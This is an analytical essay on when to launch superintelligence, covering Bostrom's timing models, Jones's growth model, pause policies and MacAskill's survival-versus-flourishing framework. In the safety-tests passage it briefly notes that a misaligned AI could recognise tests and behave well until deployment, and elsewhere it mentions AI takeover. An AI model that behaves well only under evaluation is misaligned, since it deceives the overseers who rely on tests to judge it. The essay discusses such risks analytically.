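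The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If superintelligence gave everyone the mortality of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, they could expect to live another 1,400 years. Suppose that launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately. Launching raises average life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below 97.1%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, so that people could expect 60, the limit would be 33.3%. It would rise to 66.7% if those 60 years were also twice as good as life today.

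This calculation offers only a choice between now and never. Bostrom then lets safety research reduce the risk by a fixed proportion each year, and asks how long existing people should wait. Let *m*₀ be yearly mortality today (2.5%), *m*₁ yearly mortality after a successful launch (0.07%), and *k* the continuous rate at which the risk from AI falls. The wait should end when that risk reaches

(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *k*).

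The table gives the best delay for different starting risks, taken from the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The last column, calculated from the formula, gives the risk remaining at launch for cases where waiting is better.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Start at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% | Risk when the wait ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay | 16.9 years | 93% |
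| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years | 31 years | 69% |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years | 19% |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years | 3% |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years | 1% |

(The paper prints 14.3 years where this table has 31, but its own formula gives 31.)

Long delays are worthwhile only if the risk starts very high and falls fairly slowly. If research makes AI safe quickly, people don't need to wait long, and if it achieves almost nothing, they may as well launch while they are still alive to benefit. The risks that remain at launch, shown in the last column, are more alarming than the delays. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the best plan for existing people is to launch with a 19% chance that everyone dies.

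That result assumes an annual death rate of 2.5%, which overstates the harm of waiting. At that rate, 200 million of today's eight billion people would die in the next year. The 170,000 daily deaths that Bostrom cites come to 62 million a year, or about 0.8%. His 2.5% is an average over whole lifetimes, and most people are still too young to face much risk of dying soon. With a death rate of 0.8%, the formula implies waiting until the risk falls to about 6% instead of 19%. Someone who starts with a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year should then wait about 11 years, not eight months. This makes the case for hurrying much weaker but doesn't affect the case for launching eventually.

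### Impatience and better lives

Someone might prefer a shorter life now to a gamble on a very long one. Bostrom allows for this with a pure discount rate of 3% a year, which makes 1,400 expected years worth about 33 undiscounted ones, and the 40 years people have without superintelligence worth about 18. With no safety progress, the highest acceptable risk then falls from 97% to 44%.

He also considers that life after AGI might be twice as good as life now, and that extra years might matter less to people who already have many. Most people would refuse a coin toss that would either double their remaining lifespan or kill them. To represent this caution, he raises the value of a lifespan to the power of 0.74, in line with studies of how people value longer lives. Doubling a lifespan then makes it worth 1.67 times as much. The next table shows how each step changes the best delay when the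 risk starts at 50%.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Basic model | With 3% discounting | And life twice as good | And extra years worth less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | Never launch | No delay | No delay |
| 0.1% | No delay | 142 years | No delay | 1.9 years |
| 1% | No delay | 29 years | No delay | 4.4 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |

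Discounting the future makes people more cautious because most of the extra life lies far off, while a failed launch could kill them right away. But if life after AGI would be much better, discounting can make them less cautious, because they want the improvement soon.

These choices hardly matter if safety improves quickly, but if it improves slowly they can change the answer from launching immediately to waiting more than a century. Nobody knows how quickly the risk will fall, or whether it will fall by a steady proportion, so the model is more useful for identifying which assumptions matter than for choosing a date.

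### How much risk economic growth could justify

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones considers a different benefit, economic growth. In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of human extinction each year people use it. They can stop at any time and keep what they have gained. A year of life today is worth about six times what a person consumes in a year.

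Another year of AI is worth 10% of consumption to each person, but it carries a 1% risk of death. If a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, that risk is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption, so at first the benefit is larger than the expected loss. As people get richer, their lives become more valuable relative to a further rise in consumption. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the expected loss then equals the 10% gain. As in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the timing depends on *γ*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

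| *γ* | Years of using AI | Final consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2% |

With a *γ* of 1, people should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a *γ* of 2 or 3, they should stop early, because they soon have too much to lose. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, it is as bad as losing 12% of consumption, and people shouldn't start at any of these values of *γ*.

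Bostrom notes that people in Jones's model should tolerate far more risk if AI reduces mortality as well as raising incomes. Someone who is already rich gains little from more money but still gains a great deal from another lifetime. As a simplified example, suppose that *γ* is 2 and a year of life today is worth 6 units. Even unlimited consumption could raise that only to 7, so nobody should accept more than a one-in-seven chance of extinction, about 14%, to get it. If AI also doubled life expectancy, success would be worth twice as much, and the limit would rise to 57%.

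Jones and Bostrom therefore agree that medicine matters most to the case for taking large risks. If superintelligence made people richer without greatly extending their lives, the acceptable risk would depend on how much they value wealth, and under many plausible assumptions it would be only a few percent.

### A short pause once AGI exists

Safety research may not progress at a steady rate. Bostrom expects researchers to learn fastest after AGI exists but before anyone deploys it widely, because they could then experiment on the real system and use it to speed up their work. In his scenarios, the risk falls by 5% or 10% a year before AGI arrives. After that, it falls at a yearly rate of 70% for some weeks or months, 25% for about a year, 5% or 10% for several years, and 2% from then on.

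Suppose the risk is 20% when AGI arrives and the fastest stage lasts three months. By the end of that stage, the risk is about 15%, and a year later it is 11%. Another year at the 5% rate would lower the risk by only half a percentage point, while 2.5% of people in the model would die during that year. The best pause therefore usually lasts between a few months and a few years.

If progress is fastest at that stage, hurrying to reach it can be worthwhile. Bostrom sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one of his cases, AGI would arrive in five years by default, but the best time to launch is 1.3 years from now.

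The strategy could go badly wrong if developers reached AGI quickly but then failed to pause, because people would have given up years of earlier research without getting the pause in return. Racing might bring several competitors to AGI at about the same time, and none might be willing to stop. Bostrom himself says that any current lead amounts to a few months.

The length of a fixed pause also doesn't depend on what researchers learn during it, so Bostrom adds safety tests to the model. At first, the risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, an average of 50%. Researchers run a new test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the system fails the test with a probability equal to its current risk. Leaving aside the progress between tests, one pass would lower the average estimate from 50% to about 20%, and one failure would raise it to about 80%.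 The best policy is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing. Unless the initial risk is high, that usually means launching within a year or two.

These tests are informative only because dangerous systems often fail them. A misaligned system that recognised a test could behave well until after launch, so researchers would learn much less from a pass. Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

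Other changes during the pause could also shift the best date. Waiting would become more dangerous if early AGI made wars or epidemics more likely, and less dangerous if doctors found an effective treatment for ageing. In Bostrom's example, a treatment will slow age-related decline by 90% within five years. People could then wait 50 years for safer AI with less risk of dying in the meantime than they now face in ten years.

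### Who gains from haste

A single average hides conflicts between people of different ages. Suppose the risk from AI is 20% and falls by 10% a year. When Bostrom's formula is applied to individuals, an 80-year-old with a 6% chance of dying each year should stop waiting once the risk is about 36%. The risk is already lower than that, so she wants a launch today. A healthy 20-year-old already has the mortality that superintelligence is supposed to provide, so he has nothing to gain until he grows older, and he should want to wait more than 20 years. Even if life after AGI would be far better, he should wait until the risk is below 1%. If he also discounts the future at a rate of 3%, he might accept a risk of over 20%.

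Poor and sick people may also have less to lose and more to gain. Many theories of justice give extra weight to the worst off, and Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch. He points out that the average person in a poor country has fewer years left than the average person in a rich one, even though the young in poor countries have many years ahead of them.

Some people think that about 70 years make a complete life and that further years add little. On that view, people should wait longer, because the young would lose something important if a launch failed and the old would gain very little if it succeeded. Bostrom replies that old age seems less valuable now because it often brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. Even today, many old people want to live longer. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most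 one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

He thinks concern for relatives makes little difference overall. A grandmother may want to delay superintelligence for her grandchildren's sake, but they may want it sooner for her sake.

### Objections to the calculation

The 97% figure has drawn the most criticism. In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk can also represent the expected share of people who die. On that reading, a 97% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 97% of people, with 1,400 years of life for the rest. One reader objected that almost everyone would condemn a plan to kill 97% of humanity for the survivors' benefit. Bostrom's gamble seems even worse because, as in Parfit's comparison, which used 99%, it would probably leave nobody to rebuild.

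Bostrom answered that the simple model shows when a launch would raise life expectancy, not what risk is acceptable. He added that deliberately killing people may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, and that a plan that kills most people and spares a few produces extreme inequality. Someone could reject the killing for these reasons and still accept the gamble. But the gamble still risks humanity's whole future, and the later models still allow large risks. For example, if the danger starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the wait ends under the basic timing model when the danger reaches 32%.

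Critics also argue that the paper leaves out much of what existing people want. Many people hope that humanity will continue after them, as Scheffler's thought experiment suggests, and some don't want to live for a thousand years. Bostrom answers that voters and governments give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now. But people who care very little about the distant future can still object strongly to extinction.

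Even a modest concern for humanity's survival changes the best launch date considerably. In Bostrom's basic model, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, existing people maximize their life expectancy, at about 910 years, by waiting 9.4 years. If they would give up a tenth of that to protect future generations, leaving them about 820 years, they could wait almost 20 years, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to about 6%. By the standard of Bostrom's 2003 paper, that reduction of about 12 percentage points would justify a delay of more than 100 million years.

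The model also assumes that everyone would share in the benefits. If only 1% of people received 1,400 years of life and the others still had 40, the average would be 53.6 years, and the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97% to 25%. Bostrom accepts that some countries and companies might gain far more than others, but he sets that question aside.

He also assumes that death is the worst outcome. On his account, people could accept an even higher risk of misalignment, since a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone. Critics reply that survivors could face permanent servitude or conditions worse than death. If such outcomes are at all likely, the acceptable risk is lower.

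People could also extend their lives without superintelligence, by putting more effort into ordinary medical research or by preserving bodies at very low temperatures in the hope that later doctors can revive them. Bostrom agrees that success in either field would justify a longer wait, but he thinks that progress against ageing has been slow and that few people want their bodies preserved. His tables show what would happen if mortality fell, but not how likely that is. For a 20-year-old, whose old age is half a century away, that probability may matter more than anything else in the model.

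The comparison with surgery has a further weakness. A surgeon asks the patient for consent, but whoever launches a superintelligence decides for eight billion people, including those who would refuse.

In *full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as mostly an argument for rushing, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that AI could kill him before he turns 65. Bostrom's own formula gives Haggstrom some support. It implies that if the risk from AI falls by 10% a year, a 58-year-old who has a 0.5% chance of dying each year and doesn't discount the future should wait until that risk is about 4%.

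Bostrom says he would not defend the person-affecting view as the correct one, but thinks it could be part of a better theory, or one of several views that a person weighs in their moral thinking. (*Whether unlived lives and small probabilities should count* covers the case for person-affecting views.) He left the question of what would be best for humanity's whole future to later work. This omission matters because almost none of the paper's reasons for haste count on the total view.

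### Whether to pause

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to ban advanced AI worldwide, with no fixed end date. On the total view, the time lost to a ban is hardly a reason to oppose it. If the background risk of extinction is 0.1% a year, a ten-year pause adds about one percentage point of risk, so the pause is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by more than that. For someone who thinks AI has a 20% chance of destroying humanity, this means removing only about a twentieth of the risk from AI.

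The main argument against a pause on this view is that it might increase the danger or never end. Bostrom lists many ways in which this could happen:

- Development could move to secret projects, armed forces or less cooperative countries.
- Chips and algorithms could keep improving, so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends and people have had no chance to adapt to weaker systems.
- A pause that came too early could make people unwilling to accept another one later.
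- A government or world authority strong enough to enforce the ban could become totalitarian.
- A temporary pause could turn into a permanent ban.

The last two could be existential catastrophes themselves. If a pause has a 2% chance of leading to such a catastrophe, it has to reduce the risk from AI by about two more percentage points to be worthwhile. That is a large reduction for someone who puts the risk from AI at 3%, but a small one for someone who puts it at 50%. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* also warns that a stock of unused computing power or a war could make AI more dangerous, and recommends speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones.

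These dangers are less serious for some pauses than for others. Bostrom thinks the safest is one in which the leading developer uses up its lead time on extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new authority to enforce it and ends when a competitor catches up, though that may be too soon for the pause to help. A government moratorium could last longer but might exempt the armed forces. A strict international ban could cover them too, but if it became permanent, development could not continue anywhere.

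Bostrom also suggests a more limited agreement. If American and Chinese projects were level as they approached dangerous systems, both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest AI centres were idle. Such an agreement would come at the stage when he expects safety research to achieve most. It would also suit people on both sides of the moral dispute, since even existing people with 40 years left usually gain from a short pause at that point. (*How the argument is used to set priorities* covers the pauses that companies have tried.)

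## Whether survival or the quality of the future matters more

Maxipok is Bostrom's rule of thumb to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. The rule does not distinguish among these outcomes, so a civilisation that permanently wastes a third of its potential and one that fulfils nearly all of it both count as OK.

The distinction between surviving and having a good future would hardly matter if likely futures were either nearly worthless or nearly as good as possible, because survival would then determine almost all of the future's value. Bostrom wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely scenarios divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) also quotes his suggestion that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best possible course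 over time. If so, people today can concentrate on keeping humanity safe and leave further improvements to their descendants.

William MacAskill, who wrote that paper with Guive Assadi at the research organisation Forethought, thinks that improving the futures in which humanity survives may matter about as much as making sure it survives.

### Surviving times Flourishing

MacAskill and Trammell (2025), in *The basic case for better futures*, describe the choice with two numbers. *Surviving*, or *S*, is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. *Flourishing*, or *F*, is the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it, as a share of the best feasible future. By "best feasible" they mean a future at the 99.99th percentile of how well they think things could go. The expected value of the future is then roughly

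*S* × *F*.

The comparison relies on the assumption that nobody today can affect the chance of surviving later centuries. If the world stays dangerous, as Thorstad worries it will, work on survival this century and work on improving the future both lose value by the same proportion, so neither gains an advantage.

In *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill illustrates the model with numbers close to his own views, an 80% chance of surviving and a future worth 10% of the best feasible one. The expected value is 0.8 × 0.1, or 8% of the best feasible value. Three changes would raise it:

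- **Removing all the risk** gives 1 × 0.1 = 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points.
- **Perfecting the future** gives 0.8 × 1 = 80%, a gain of 72 points.
- **Raising Flourishing from 10% to 12.5%** gives 0.8 × 0.125 = 10%, a gain of 2 points.

A modest improvement in the quality of the future would therefore do as much good as eliminating every existential risk this century. The next table shows how the comparison depends on the starting numbers. All but the last row use values from the two essays.

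| Surviving | Flourishing | Gain from removing all risk | Gain from perfecting the future | Second gain divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 17.5 points | 32.5 points | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25 points | 90.25 points | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01 points | 98.01 points | 9,801 |
| 5% | 50% | 47.5 points | 2.5 points | 0.05 |

MacAskill and Trammell put the ratio at around 100. The last row describes someone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that superintelligence will probably kill everyone, but expects survivors to do fairly well. For that person, survival is the larger problem by a factor of 19. The two problems are equally large when *S* and *F* are equal. Otherwise, the larger problem is the one whose value is further from 100%.

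MacAskill and Trammell add that the worlds people save from catastrophe may be worse than average. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and Flourishing at 19%, or badly run, with a 38% risk and Flourishing at 1%. The average risk is still 20% and average Flourishing is still 10%. But if somebody prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that the world is badly run, so the future is worth, on average, only 1.9% of the best feasible one. Removing all the risk therefore gains about 0.4 percentage points instead of 2.

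The correlation could also run the other way. If AI can become extremely capable with little computing power, a takeover is more likely, but the same computers could also support a more valuable future. MacAskill and Trammell think the first effect is probably stronger, though they call the question debatable.

### What an extra year of work could achieve

These ratios compare the value of solving each problem completely, but we are not close to perfecting the future. To compare the next year of work on each problem, we also need to know how neglected each one is and how easy it is to make progress on.

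MacAskill and Trammell guess that Flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than Surviving. Most people don't want to die, and they will probably demand more protection as the dangers become clearer. US agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that rate, Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion for a reduction of 0.1 percentage points in the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone in the country. Few people care as much about how their descendants use distant galaxies. The trillion-dollar figure is shaky because agencies designed the measure for much smaller trade-offs, but the difference in public concern is real.

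The same difference also makes Flourishing harder to work on. A company can pay for alignment research on its own, but rules on the rights of digital minds or the ownership of other star systems need governments to agree. Some people would lose from good rules and would fight them. The work might also come too late, so it looks better if AGI is at least three years away. MacAskill and Trammell guess that these problems make progress on Flourishing 10 to 100 times harder per unit of effort, which roughly cancels the advantage of its being neglected.

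If everything else cancels out, Flourishing should be about 100 times more important than survival, because its scale is about 100 times larger. MacAskill claims only that it is "in the same ballpark", and he names tractability as the strongest argument against his view. On these figures, the two kinds of work would be equally valuable only if progress on Flourishing were 1,000 to 10,000 times harder. MacAskill and Trammell argue that problems rarely differ that much in difficulty. They add that a decade ago, work on AI takeover seemed nearly hopeless and had almost no organisations to fund, while now it has dozens.

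That precedent is encouraging, but AI safety researchers can test their methods on today's systems, while people who work on Flourishing have fewer ways to tell whether they are succeeding. MacAskill and Trammell suggest starting with small versions of the larger questions, such as who may mine asteroids and which values today's AI systems should have.

### How a wonderful future could miss most of its value

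The case for Flourishing depends on *F* being low, which may seem odd. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people at any time, free to live almost as they like, with no war, little suffering among animals or digital minds, and a restored natural world. Most people would consider that close to ideal. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that such a society could still make mistakes that cost it most of its potential value, and that its citizens might never notice:

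- **Population.** On the total view, a small, happy society wastes almost everything the universe could have supported. On a view that counts only lives above some minimum standard, a huge population of modestly good lives could be worse than nothing.
- **Digital minds.** People might own them like software and treat them badly. If digital minds could vote and multiplied quickly, they might soon control society, which would be a disaster if human values have special importance.
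- **Well-being.** If only pleasure counts, rich lives full of friendship and achievement may use resources that could have produced far more happiness. If friendship and achievement matter in themselves, a universe of blissful machines loses nearly everything.
- **Space.** A first-come, first-served rule could leave a few people in control of most stars. Equal shares might leave many stars with people who waste them.

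These examples don't depend on one moral theory being right. For each question, one answer would be a catastrophe on some reasonable view and the opposite answer would be a catastrophe on another, so no answer is safe on every reasonable view. History gives some support to the worry. Most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies that accepted slavery, the subjugation of women or brutal punishments, often without seeing anything wrong with them.

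One severe flaw can ruin a future if the future's value is the product of several factors rather than their sum. If five factors, such as freedom, happiness and diversity, each reach 90% of their maximum, the product is 59%. If four reach 100% and the fifth reaches 5%, the average is 81%, but the product is 5%.

Moorhouse and MacAskill develop this into a toy model in which each factor is equally likely to have any value between zero and one. With five independent factors, the average product is about 0.03. A future better than three-quarters of the others scores 0.034, while one better than 99.9% of them scores 0.48. If 0.48 counts as the best feasible score, the average future achieves about 6.5% of it, and fewer than one future in 50 achieves half.

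The result depends on the factors being independent, but a society wise enough to treat digital minds well might also make good decisions about space and population. If all five factors always had the same value, the average future would achieve about 17% instead of 6.5%. That still leaves a great deal of room for improvement, but nobody knows how many factors there are, how they are related, or whether multiplying them is right.

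### How much risk the best future is worth

The meaning of "10% as good" raises a harder problem. Moorhouse and MacAskill define value through gambles, so a future is worth 10% of the best feasible one if getting it for certain is exactly as good as a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction. Anyone who says a typical future is worth 10% must therefore prefer an 11% chance of the best future and an 89% chance of extinction to getting the typical future for certain.

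MacAskill himself finds some gambles like this hard to accept. In Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium* (2025), a written discussion on the EA Forum, he imagined a flourishing civilisation that stays in the Solar System for five billion years. About 10²² stars are within reach. If value grows in proportion to resources, it would be better to give up that civilisation for a one in 10²² chance of an ideal society around all of them, with near-certain extinction otherwise. He called that "wild", and said he would also hesitate to accept a 90% chance of extinction for a 10% chance of a civilisation 20 times as large.

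People who share this reaction should probably think that value has an upper limit, or at least grows more slowly than resources. A common-sense utopia could then be nearly as good as the best feasible future, which would make *F* higher and survival more important. But views with an upper limit have their own problems (see *Whether unlived lives and small probabilities should count*), and MacAskill said he had no positive view that he was excited about.

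A low *F* also doesn't mean a bleak future. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, one of the essayists points out that our own world, even without its suffering, might be worth no more than a hundred-thousandth of the best future.

### Whether people would aim for the best future

Even if very few possible futures are close to the best, people might reach one by aiming for it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, yet aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. Future people with superintelligent advisers might likewise work out what is best and then do it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by the same two authors, considers how likely that is. Readers of their drafts were more optimistic than the two had expected, and many thought that even a world dictator would have a good chance of discovering what is valuable and pursuing it.

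Moorhouse and MacAskill are less hopeful. People with very different beliefs agree today about the value of health, wealth and freedom, but those things are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of them, people have to decide what to use them for, and advanced technology would let a hedonist and a monk pursue completely different lives. Past moral progress is also weaker evidence than it looks, because we judge it by the values it produced. And while workers and women campaigned for their own rights, some victims of future mistakes won't be able to protest. For example, a company could design digital servants that never complain.

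Better advice might not solve this. If there are objective moral truths, they may seem strange or demanding, and people might ignore them or avoid hearing the arguments for them. If there are none, people who start from different values have little reason to end up agreeing, however long they reflect.

Wealth might make people more generous, since even a billionaire has little use for yet another house. Someone who controlled whole galaxies and had even a slight wish to do good might devote nearly all of them to it. The evidence so far is discouraging. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. Others might use their galaxies to build shrines to themselves, or to pursue sincere but mistaken ideals.

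Trade is the more promising route, because it works even if only a minority cares about the right things. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and a few are total utilitarians. The majority could have the Milky Way, and the utilitarians could have the other 20 billion galaxies within reach. Each group would get nearly everything it wanted. Trade works much less well if two groups both want every star for different purposes, or if a dictator has left nobody to trade with.

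Groups that can trade can also make threats. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture billions of them unless people who do care hand over their resources. If those people give in, they lose power to someone with worse values. If they refuse and the threat is carried out, the suffering could cancel much of the good in the rest of the universe. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not studied threats deeply, which leaves a large gap in the case for relying on trade.

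In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it could be. Early versions of the arguments for convergence and trade raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and closer analysis lowered it to between 5% and 10%. At *S* = 80%, raising the estimate from 1% to 10% reduces the ratio in the earlier table from 396 to 36, so his conclusion holds despite the large change in his estimate.

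### The case against a two-valued future

*Beyond Existential Risk* turns these doubts into an argument against maxipok. MacAskill and Assadi split the effect of any action into two parts. Let *P* be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* the expected value of the future if people avoid it. If an action changes them from *P*₀ and *K*₀ to *P*₁ and *K*₁, its total effect is

(*P*₁ − *P*₀) × *K*₀ + *P*₁ × (*K*₁ − *K*₀).

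The part before the plus sign comes from making catastrophe less likely, and the rest from making the surviving future better or worse. Maxipok is a good guide only if the best actions get nearly all their value from making catastrophe less likely.

They give an example in which maxipok fails. Terrorists have a 1% chance of killing everyone with engineered diseases this century, and a strong world government could reduce that to zero. But the government would also permanently reduce the value of civilisation by 5%, because it would be more authoritarian and less diverse. If the future is otherwise worth 1 and faces no other risk, removing the risk adds 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 to expected value, and the lower quality subtracts 1 × 0.05 = 0.05. Under maxipok, the government is the better choice, even though it lowers expected value by 0.04.

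The example assumes that a future can permanently lose 5% of its value. Someone who thinks futures are either nearly worthless or nearly perfect would deny that, perhaps because good societies would eventually correct the loss. This reason again relies on the hope about convergence. MacAskill and Assadi consider two further defences.

One reason survival might matter more is that value may have an upper limit. The limit would have to be low enough for most surviving civilisations to come close to it, but far enough above the value of the present world that an enormous amount would still depend on survival. An upper limit would not restrict how bad the future could be, which matters for futures full of suffering.

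The other defence is that the best use of resources is vastly better than any other. If one arrangement of matter produced a thousand times as much value as the alternatives, a civilisation that didn't use it would achieve almost none of the value it could. MacAskill and Assadi are undecided about whether such arrangements exist. In one survey, over half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But few of us would give up ten years as good as the best moments of our lives for three days of the best possible experience and ten neutral years, though we should if that experience were much more than a thousand times better than those moments. Our imagination may be a poor guide, because we didn't evolve to feel as good as possible.

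Even if this second defence is right about value, future people might divide the stars among groups. If those who want the best arrangement control 30% of the resources, the future is about 30% as good as it could be, and if they control 31%, it is about 31% as good. Small changes in who holds power could then matter enormously, even if they neither caused nor prevented a catastrophe. This is the most convincing part of the paper because it doesn't require agreement about what the best arrangement is.

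### What counts as a catastrophe

Defenders of maxipok can answer that Bostrom's definition of existential risk already covers the worst of these losses, such as a permanent tyranny. Part of the disagreement is therefore about which losses count as existential.

In MacAskill and Trammell's model, humanity fails to survive only if the future is worth less than about 0.1% of the best feasible one. A future worth 1% of the best therefore counts as survival, although many people would call the loss of the other 99% drastic.

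Where we draw the line between survival and existential catastrophe can reverse the result. Suppose there is an 80% chance of surviving in their sense. Of the surviving futures, 90% are worth 1% of the best feasible future, and the other 10% are worth 91%. *F* is then 10%, as in MacAskill's illustration, so Flourishing is 36 times as large a problem as survival. If we keep the same probabilities and values but call the futures worth 1% existential catastrophes, *S* falls to 8% and *F* rises to 91%. Avoiding catastrophe would then gain 83 percentage points, and perfecting the futures that still count as survival would gain less than one.

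Moving the line saves maxipok only because the futures in the example fall into two groups. If all surviving futures were worth about 10%, the new line would count either all of them as catastrophes or none. Moving the line also makes maxipok a much broader rule. People who followed it would have to worry about the ownership of space and the treatment of digital minds as well as engineered viruses and misaligned AI, which is largely what MacAskill wants. He and Trammell admit that their own line is awkward, since it counts some AI takeovers and coups as failures to survive and others as poor futures.

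Much of the practical work affects both survival and the quality of the future. Aligning AI makes a takeover less likely, and may also make the future better if one happens anyway. A participant in the EA Forum's *Discussion Thread* on the question thought that work on existential risk from AI was almost entirely about improving futures in which "we" survive, because intelligent life would continue even if every human died.

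### Whether anything but extinction lasts

That comment came from a week of debate in March 2025 about whether additional work does more good by reducing the chance of "our" extinction or by increasing the value of futures in which we survive (EA Forum, *Existential Choices Debate Week*, 2025). Users placed themselves on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement, and could explain or change their votes.

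The organisers defined "our" as all intelligent life that began on Earth, which made extinction less likely than most people assume. Fin Moorhouse put its probability this century at much less than 1%, because AI systems would probably outlive any disaster they caused. MacAskill put the chance of passing a point of no return at 1% to 5%, for example if a disaster killed humans and most other mammals and no comparable intelligence ever evolved again. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a halt to advanced AI, put the risk at about 90% without a global ban. He expected misaligned superintelligence to destroy the biosphere and didn't think the machines left behind would matter morally.

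The philosopher Andreas Mogensen made the most important case for survival. Extinction is permanent, whereas later generations can undo nearly any improvement in values or institutions. They can also correct their ancestors' mistakes, which makes it less urgent for us to get everything right now. Unless some kind of lock-in preserves its results, an effort to improve the future therefore seems much more likely to lose its effect over time than an effort to prevent extinction.

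The value of improving the future depends on how likely the improvement is to last. In MacAskill's illustration, raising Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% is as good as removing all existential risk. If the improvement has only a 10% chance of lasting, it is as good as removing a tenth of the risk, and if the chance is one in 1,000, a thousandth.

MacAskill replied that lock-in this century is considerably more likely than extinction. Mogensen's instinct was that extinction is at least as likely, though he said he hadn't thought about it much. Both views were guesses, and some of the difference may come from what each counts as lock-in.

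*Beyond Existential Risk* describes two ways early choices could become permanent. First, AI systems could enforce a constitution indefinitely, as *Whether superintelligence would make the survivors safe* explains. Second, whoever first settles a star system might be able to hold it against a much stronger attacker, because attackers would have to hit targets light years away and defenders could surround themselves with dust clouds or threaten to destroy whatever the attackers wanted. If so, the first division of space could last as long as the stars do.

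If so, seemingly temporary events could determine who is in power when things become permanent. A dictator might secure power for ten years, use that time to secure another twenty, and still be in office when AGI arrives. The values that developers give the first human-level AI systems and the early rules on digital minds and space could matter for the same reason.

This reply answers Mogensen only if people can tell which early choices will last and whether those choices will make the future better or worse. They can probably judge some in advance, such as whether to let one person control the most powerful AI systems. The eventual effects of a treaty on asteroid mining are much harder to predict, so cluelessness is an even bigger problem for such proposals than for work on survival.

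MacAskill and Assadi also use the worry about washing out as an argument against maxipok. If only the end of civilisation has permanent effects, people should try to prevent only that. An AI takeover might not qualify, even if it killed every human, because a civilisation of machines would continue. People who hold this view could then lose their main reason to work on alignment. They could reply that the machines would be unconscious, or that the machines' values would never drift back towards anything worthwhile, but the second reply accepts that values can be locked in.

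### Whose idea of better

Nearly everyone wants humanity to survive, but people disagree bitterly about what would make its future good. One participant in the symposium argued that this gives work on preventing extinction far more potential allies than work on improving the future. Another, the AI researcher Tyler John, offered what he called a cynical and oversimplified view that attempts to change humanity's long-term course are power grabs by people with particular values.

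MacAskill tries to avoid this by refusing to specify an ideal society. He thinks committing to one now would be a great mistake, since we know so little about what is possible or right. He aims for what he calls "viatopia", a condition from which society can steer itself towards the best outcomes, whatever they are. He expects this to mean very low existential risk, room for many moral views, and major decisions that people make thoughtfully and can still shape. This could involve spreading control of advanced AI among several countries and companies, putting expiry dates on important treaties, or delaying claims to other star systems.

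Much of this would appeal to people who disagree about nearly everything else, because it protects each of them from being ruled by the others. It also answers part of Mogensen's case by protecting the power to correct mistakes. But it isn't neutral, because someone who believes that a single faith is true, or that space should remain untouched, may see open-ended reflection as a defeat. And a society that keeps every question open may find it harder to prevent the next dangerous invention, which brings back the conflict between freedom and safety.

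### Futures worse than extinction

The discussion so far has treated survival as valuable, and MacAskill and Trammell explicitly assume that *F* is positive. They classify risks of astronomical suffering ("s-risks") as threats to Flourishing. Large enough s-risks could make *F* negative, in which case reducing the risk of extinction would make the expected future worse.

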